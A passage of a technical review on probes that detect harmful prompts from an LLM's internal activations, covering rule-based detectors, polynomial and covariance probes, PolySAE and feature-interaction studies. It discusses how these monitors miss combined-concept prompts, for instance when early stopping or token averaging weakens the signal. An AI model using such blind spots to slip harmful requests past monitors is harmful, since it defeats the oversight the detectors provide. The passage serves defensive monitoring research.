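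The claim that GAVEL needs no retraining applies only to changes in the rules. If the elements already exist, an operator can add an exception or a new combination by editing one line, even if the combination appears in no training data. Adding a new element requires new texts and retraining the network. Moving to another model requires collecting the activations again, but the texts and rules carry over. The same texts and rules worked on four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the paper tested no larger models. Running the network adds less than 1% to the time per token.

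When a rule matches, an operator can also see which elements triggered it and on which tokens. Reading the phishing rule is enough to notice that it leaves out deception and that its two versions differ, whereas finding the same flaws in a learned classifier would require testing. But the network that detects the elements is itself a learned classifier, and the election results suggest that it does not always follow the written definitions. An auditor would therefore have to test each element on harmless examples as well as read the rules.

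## Probes that multiply internal signals

A rule that joins two elements with AND only works if someone has already named both elements. A probe can instead learn from labelled prompts which internal signals matter together, as long as its formula can multiply them. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built such a probe, called a truncated polynomial classifier, which adds products of activations to an ordinary linear probe.

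### From sums to products

If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations for a prompt, a linear probe's score is

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

before σ turns it into a probability. The polynomial adds a term for every pair of activations, then for every triple, and so on:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

Oldfield and colleagues went up to the fifth degree, because the scores levelled off when they tried degrees up to ten.

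A layer with 5,000 activations has 25 million pairs, counting both orders, and 125 billion triples. Learning a separate weight for each is impractical, so the researchers use a "low-rank" form. It replaces the degree-k term with powers of a few weighted sums:

Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ, for r = 1 to R

Here each uᵣ is a list of 5,000 weights, each λᵣ is a single number, and R is the rank. With a rank of 64, the pair term needs 64 × 5,000 + 64 parameters, or about 320,000 instead of 25 million. The triple term adds the same number.

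It may seem odd that squares of sums can stand in for products. Let A be the strength of "child" in the activations and B the strength of "betting", and suppose that a weighted sum of activations gives each of them. Then

AB = ((A + B)² − (A − B)²) / 4

A + B and A − B are also weighted sums of activations, so this product uses two of the 64 squares, with λ = 1/4 for (A + B)² and −1/4 for (A − B)². If both concepts are present at strength 1, the product is (4 − 0)/4 = 1. If only one is present, it is (1 − 1)/4 = 0.

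Adding driving (C) and whisky (D) gives AB + CD, the score that solved the earlier four-concept case. It takes four squares.

At two squares per pair, a rank of 64 has room for only 32 unrelated pairs. It can cover many more if the pairs share a pattern. For example,

child × (betting + whisky + tattoos)

covers three pairs but is still a product of two sums, so it also takes two squares. The limit therefore pushes the probe towards general patterns, such as a child with an activity meant for adults. This could help it recognise pairs that were missing from its training data, although it would also raise the score of a parent's question about any of these activities. With a rank of 1, the probe often failed to improve on the linear one.

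### Training and stopping one degree at a time

The researchers train the polynomial in stages:

1. They train the linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. They add the pair term and train only the new weights, which learn to correct the linear probe's errors.
3. They freeze those weights too, add the triple term, and continue in the same way up to the fifth degree.

The result works as a classifier after any stage. When they trained the full polynomial in one go instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

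An operator can choose one degree for all prompts or set a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5. With a threshold, the calculation proceeds one degree at a time and stops as soon as the probability falls below τ or rises above 1 − τ. On Gemma 3 27B, the threshold method often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

Early stopping can miss combined-concept prompts, much like cascades that escalate only the prompts flagged by a low-compute first stage. Suppose that τ is 0.2 and the linear probe gives a prompt a score of −2 because nothing in it looks harmful alone. The probability is σ(−2) = 0.12, so the calculation stops and the prompt passes. If the pair term added 4, the score would be +2 and the probability 0.88, but the probe never computes that term. Lowering τ to 0.05 would let the calculation continue for this prompt,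 but it would also mean more computation on harmless ones. An operator who cares about combinations would do better to compute the pair term for every prompt, since it takes little computation compared with running a guard model.

### Results on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues tested the probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get around safeguards. It has about 86,800 training examples, a fifth of which they used for validation, and 1,700 test examples. They trained probes on four models and, for each probe, chose the better of two layers by validation score. The table shows F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs. The "bilinear" probe uses only products of pairs, and the "MLP" is a small neural network with about as many parameters as the polynomial.

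| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe on every model, but by only 0.9 points on average and by almost nothing on Qwen3. One percentage point of accuracy on this test set is 17 prompts, so a different set of prompts could easily change the order of the closest results. On Gemma, the bilinear probe comes within 0.1 points of the polynomial with a quarter of the parameters, and on Llama it beats the polynomial. Products of three or more activations therefore seem to add little.

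The choice of layer matters about as much as multiplying the signals. For Llama 3.2 3B, the main comparison considered only layers 16 and 20. In a wider search, layer 12 had the best validation scores for both probes. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 and the polynomial probe 84.78. Most of the 1.24-point gain in the table disappears when the linear probe uses a better layer.

The gains are much larger for some kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information, and on those about stereotypes and discrimination. Interactions plausibly matter in these categories, because a person's name and a request for a home address are ordinary separately but not together. However, these are the largest gains among many categories, each with only a fraction of the test prompts,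 and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probe caught more harmful prompts or raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers also applied the Gemma probes from layer 40 to other datasets without retraining them. The "early-exit MLP" in the table is a neural network that, like the polynomial, can stop early.

| Test set | Probe | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
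| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 46.3 |
| ToxicChat | Early-exit MLP | 82.8% | 10.1% | 53.0 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| OpenAI moderation set | Linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 66.3 |
| OpenAI moderation set | Early-exit MLP | 89.7% | 34.5% | 67.4 |
| OpenAI moderation set | Polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 69.0 |

The ToxicChat result is the paper's best evidence for multiplying signals. The polynomial probe caught more harmful prompts than the linear probe and flagged about a third fewer harmless ones, so a different threshold alone can't explain the improvement. Of 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, the polynomial probe caught all 200 and the linear probe caught 198.

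The false positive rates are still high, especially on the moderation set. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different standards of harm. For instance, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless. The comparison also uses layer 40, where the linear probe is relatively weak. On WildGuardMix, it scored 86.86 at that layer and 88.03 at layer 32.

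All of the probes beat Llama Guard 3, which scored 76.85 on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3 has about 8 billion parameters, while the polynomial probe has 1.4 million. The test favoured the probes, however, because they had trained on WildGuardMix examples and Llama Guard 3 had not.

### Why the average gains may be small

One possible explanation is that the model's own layers have already computed the combination, which leaves the products little to add. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers some support for this, since in its tests on recorded actions of AI agents, a linear readout of the internal states identified risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models did. Whether an agent's actions are safe often depends on how several steps fit together, so a linear readout can evidently work for harm that is more complex than a single word.

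This explanation may be incomplete, because it implies that products should help most in early layers, before the model has combined much. In the layer search on Llama 3.2 3B, however, the polynomial's advantage on the test set was between −0.05 and 0.28 points at layers 8, 10 and 12, but 1.30 at layer 16 and 1.04 at layer 20. Llama 3.1 8B shows no clear trend. Perhaps the relevant signals are already easy to read by layer 8 and become more entangled later, as the model starts choosing its next word. Testing the first few layers would help settle this.

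A simpler explanation is that the WildGuardMix benchmark was not built from combined-concept prompts, and many of its harmful prompts probably contain openly harmful content that a linear probe can detect. If 2% of the test prompts depended on a combination and the products corrected the verdict on half of them, accuracy would rise by only one percentage point, even though the probe had improved greatly on the prompts that matter here. A slight improvement on all prompts could produce the same published averages.

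Part of the gain from multiplying signals also failed to carry over to the test set. On validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on Qwen3 and 2.08 on Llama. On the test set, it won by only 0.04 and 1.24. All the probes scored about 10 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation, a far bigger gap than any between the probes.

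A direct test would compare linear and bilinear probes at the same false positive rate, using four-cell groups of prompts like those for "child" and "betting", along with benign twins. If the linear probe did just as well, the model would already have computed the combination. Otherwise, the difference would measure what multiplication adds.

### What averaging over tokens loses

The activations in these formulas are averages over all the tokens in a prompt. The product of two averages is

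(average of A) × (average of B) = (1/T²) Σ AₛBₜ

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over every pair of positions s and t. The probe can therefore combine a child mentioned at the start with a bet mentioned at the end. But it gives the same value if the two words are in adjacent, connected phrases or in unrelated paragraphs, because the average discards position. This is the problem that GAVEL's rules have with elements that merely share a window.

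Averaging also weakens products faster than single signals. If A and B each have strength 1 on one token of a 20-token prompt and 0 elsewhere, their averages are 0.05 and the product of those averages is 0.0025. Adding 20 neutral tokens halves each average but cuts the product to a quarter, or to an eighth for a product of three signals. The real loss may be milder, since later tokens can carry information about earlier ones. Still, in a long, mostly harmless prompt, the pair term could become too weak to detect a combination while the linear term could still detect a single suspicious word.

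Other ways of reading the tokens can do better, at least for simpler probes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit covering 20 domains, probes that read only the last token, which can reflect the whole text, had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 when averaging over all tokens and 0.88 when taking the maximum. For long inputs, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* proposes that each part of the probe use its highest-scoring token, so that harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful passage. This would help with a combined-concept prompt only if at least one token reflected the combination.

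A covariance probe multiplies the signals at each token before it averages them. The basic quantity is

(1/T) Σ AₜBₜ

which is large only if A and B are strong at the same positions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this captures how activations vary together across a text, which averaging the activations first would miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses such a probe to look for sabotage and deception by AI systems. It first subtracts each signal's average, so that it measures whether two signals rise and fall together.

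That probe receives no information about token positions either, so shuffling the activations within its window would not change the score. The score can still depend on word order, because the activations themselves reflect it.

### Pairs of neurons are not pairs of concepts

With a linear probe, the contribution of activation i to the score is simply wᵢzᵢ. The polynomial allows the same calculation for a pair:

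cᵢⱼ = 2zᵢzⱼ Σ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ

This is exactly how much the pair adds to the score. An MLP has no comparable term for each pair. Oldfield and colleagues present this per-pair term as the polynomial's advantage over neural networks of the same size, which are similarly accurate.

The explanation is exact but hard to use. In the paper's example, the first two degrees gave a blunt request about a weapon a score of 18.11. Two of the strongest pairs added 0.005 each, less than 0.03% of that total. Gemma has 5,376 activations at that layer, which form 14.4 million distinct pairs, so an auditor would have to examine a very large number of them to account for the score. The pairs also have no obvious meaning. Learning that neuron 4830 interacted with neuron 2483 doesn't tell the auditor whether the probe responded to a harmful relation, the style of the request or an accident of the training data.

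Oldfield and colleagues suggest applying the polynomial to features from a sparse autoencoder instead, since these are often easier to interpret. For example, the classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) adds up weighted features, and for one jailbreak the largest contributions included 13.44 from a feature interpreted as "harmful AI responses" and 4.05 from one for "dual-mode jailbreaks". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a small set of features can classify toxic text well even without a trained classifier on top. But the weighted sum in *When Benchmarks Lie* has no terms for pairs of features, so it can respond to a combination only if some feature already represents it.

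Sparse features would also give far fewer nonzero products. If an autoencoder has 16,384 features but only 64 can be active on a token, at most 2,016 pairs can contribute at that token. A reviewer could sort these pairs by the size of their contribution and read the top few.

### PolySAE

In *PolySAE*, first posted in February 2026, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, including Oldfield, built products of features into the autoencoder itself. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations by adding up its features. Their example of the problem with this is "Starbucks". If the autoencoder gives the company its own feature, that hides any connection to "star" and "coffee". If it uses those two features instead, it cannot tell Starbucks from a text that happens to mention a star and some coffee.

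PolySAE keeps the usual method of finding features but reconstructs the activations as

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

where z is now the list of features, z ⊗ z contains all products of two features, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z all products of three. A, B and Γ are tables of weights that determine what each feature, pair or triple adds to the reconstruction. A low-rank form keeps the added cost to about 3% of the parameters on GPT-2 Small. Among the pairs it learned are "star" with "coffee" for Starbucks, and "genetic" with "mod" for genetically modified trees.

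The most useful result for detecting harmful combinations may be that most pairs of features have a negligible interaction. The 10,000 most active features form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a noticeable interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these for how well the interaction matched the combined meaning of the two features, and only 8,550, or 12%, scored above 0.9. This would give a detector a much shorter list of pairs to consider. But PolySAE learned its interactions by reconstructing ordinary web text, so a rare harmful pair such as "child" and "betting" might not be on the list. The ratings also rely on one language model's judgement.

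How strongly two features interacted was almost unrelated to how often they appeared together (a correlation of 0.06). This is encouraging for a harm detector, because a pair can be common without being harmful. Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because features that are often active together tend to have a high covariance almost by definition.

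PolySAE's main result is an average gain of about 8 points in F1 when a classifier predicts a text's category from a single feature. The six tasks include identifying a text's language, its news topic and the sentiment of product reviews. The gain averaged 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3.3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, so it is unclear how much of it would remain on current models. The classifier never uses a product of features, because the products occur only in the reconstruction. The result suggests that adding products makes the individual features cleaner, but it doesn't show whether the products themselves can detect anything.

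In the steering experiment, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations to push it towards the combined concept, but left out the product term. PolySAE's directions made the intended word more likely, relative to other words, in 71% of 324 cases. They did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts. None of these experiments involved harmful prompts or attacks.

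### Measuring what sums leave out

In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked how well the effects of individual features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted a model that adds up one effect per feature. The "additivity residual" is the share of the variation that this sum fails to explain:

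SAR₁ = (variance left after the best additive fit) / (total variance)

SAR₂ is the same quantity after adding pair effects. Each pair effect is the interaction defined at the start of this report, averaged over different sets of other features.

Interactions can be important even when the residual is small. Suppose a response equals 1 when two features are both present and 0 in the other three cases. The best additive fit predicts 0.75 with both features, 0.25 with either one and −0.25 with neither. Its average squared error is 1/16 and the total variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is only one-third. The additive fit explains the other two-thirds of the variance, even though neither feature has any effect alone.

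The main tests covered three models and six behaviours in each, such as copying a name, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject. The typical SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so individual effects explained at least 92% of the variation. Adding the effects of pairs still improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of feature subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

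Interactions mattered much more when the researchers added features to steer a model. They used 16 published steering features in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how 1,024 combinations affected its accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted their predictions on half of the combinations and tested them on the other half.

| Prediction of steering effects | Unexplained variation | Rank correlation | Ordering error |
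|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects only | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.144 |
| With pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.061 |

The results varied widely by subject. The rank correlation improved in 10 of 14 subjects. It rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so part of this variation may be noise.

The study tests behaviour and steering, not attack detection. It measures how features jointly affect what a model does, while a detector has to decide whether the features in a prompt jointly indicate harm. The method could come closer to that question if it measured the model's tendency to refuse, as in the four-cell contrast in *Compositional Unalignment*. Removing "child" and "betting" separately and together would then show how much of a refusal depends on the pair. But the method could explain a refusal only through features the autoencoder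 had found, and it would reveal little about a harmful combination the model had failed to register.
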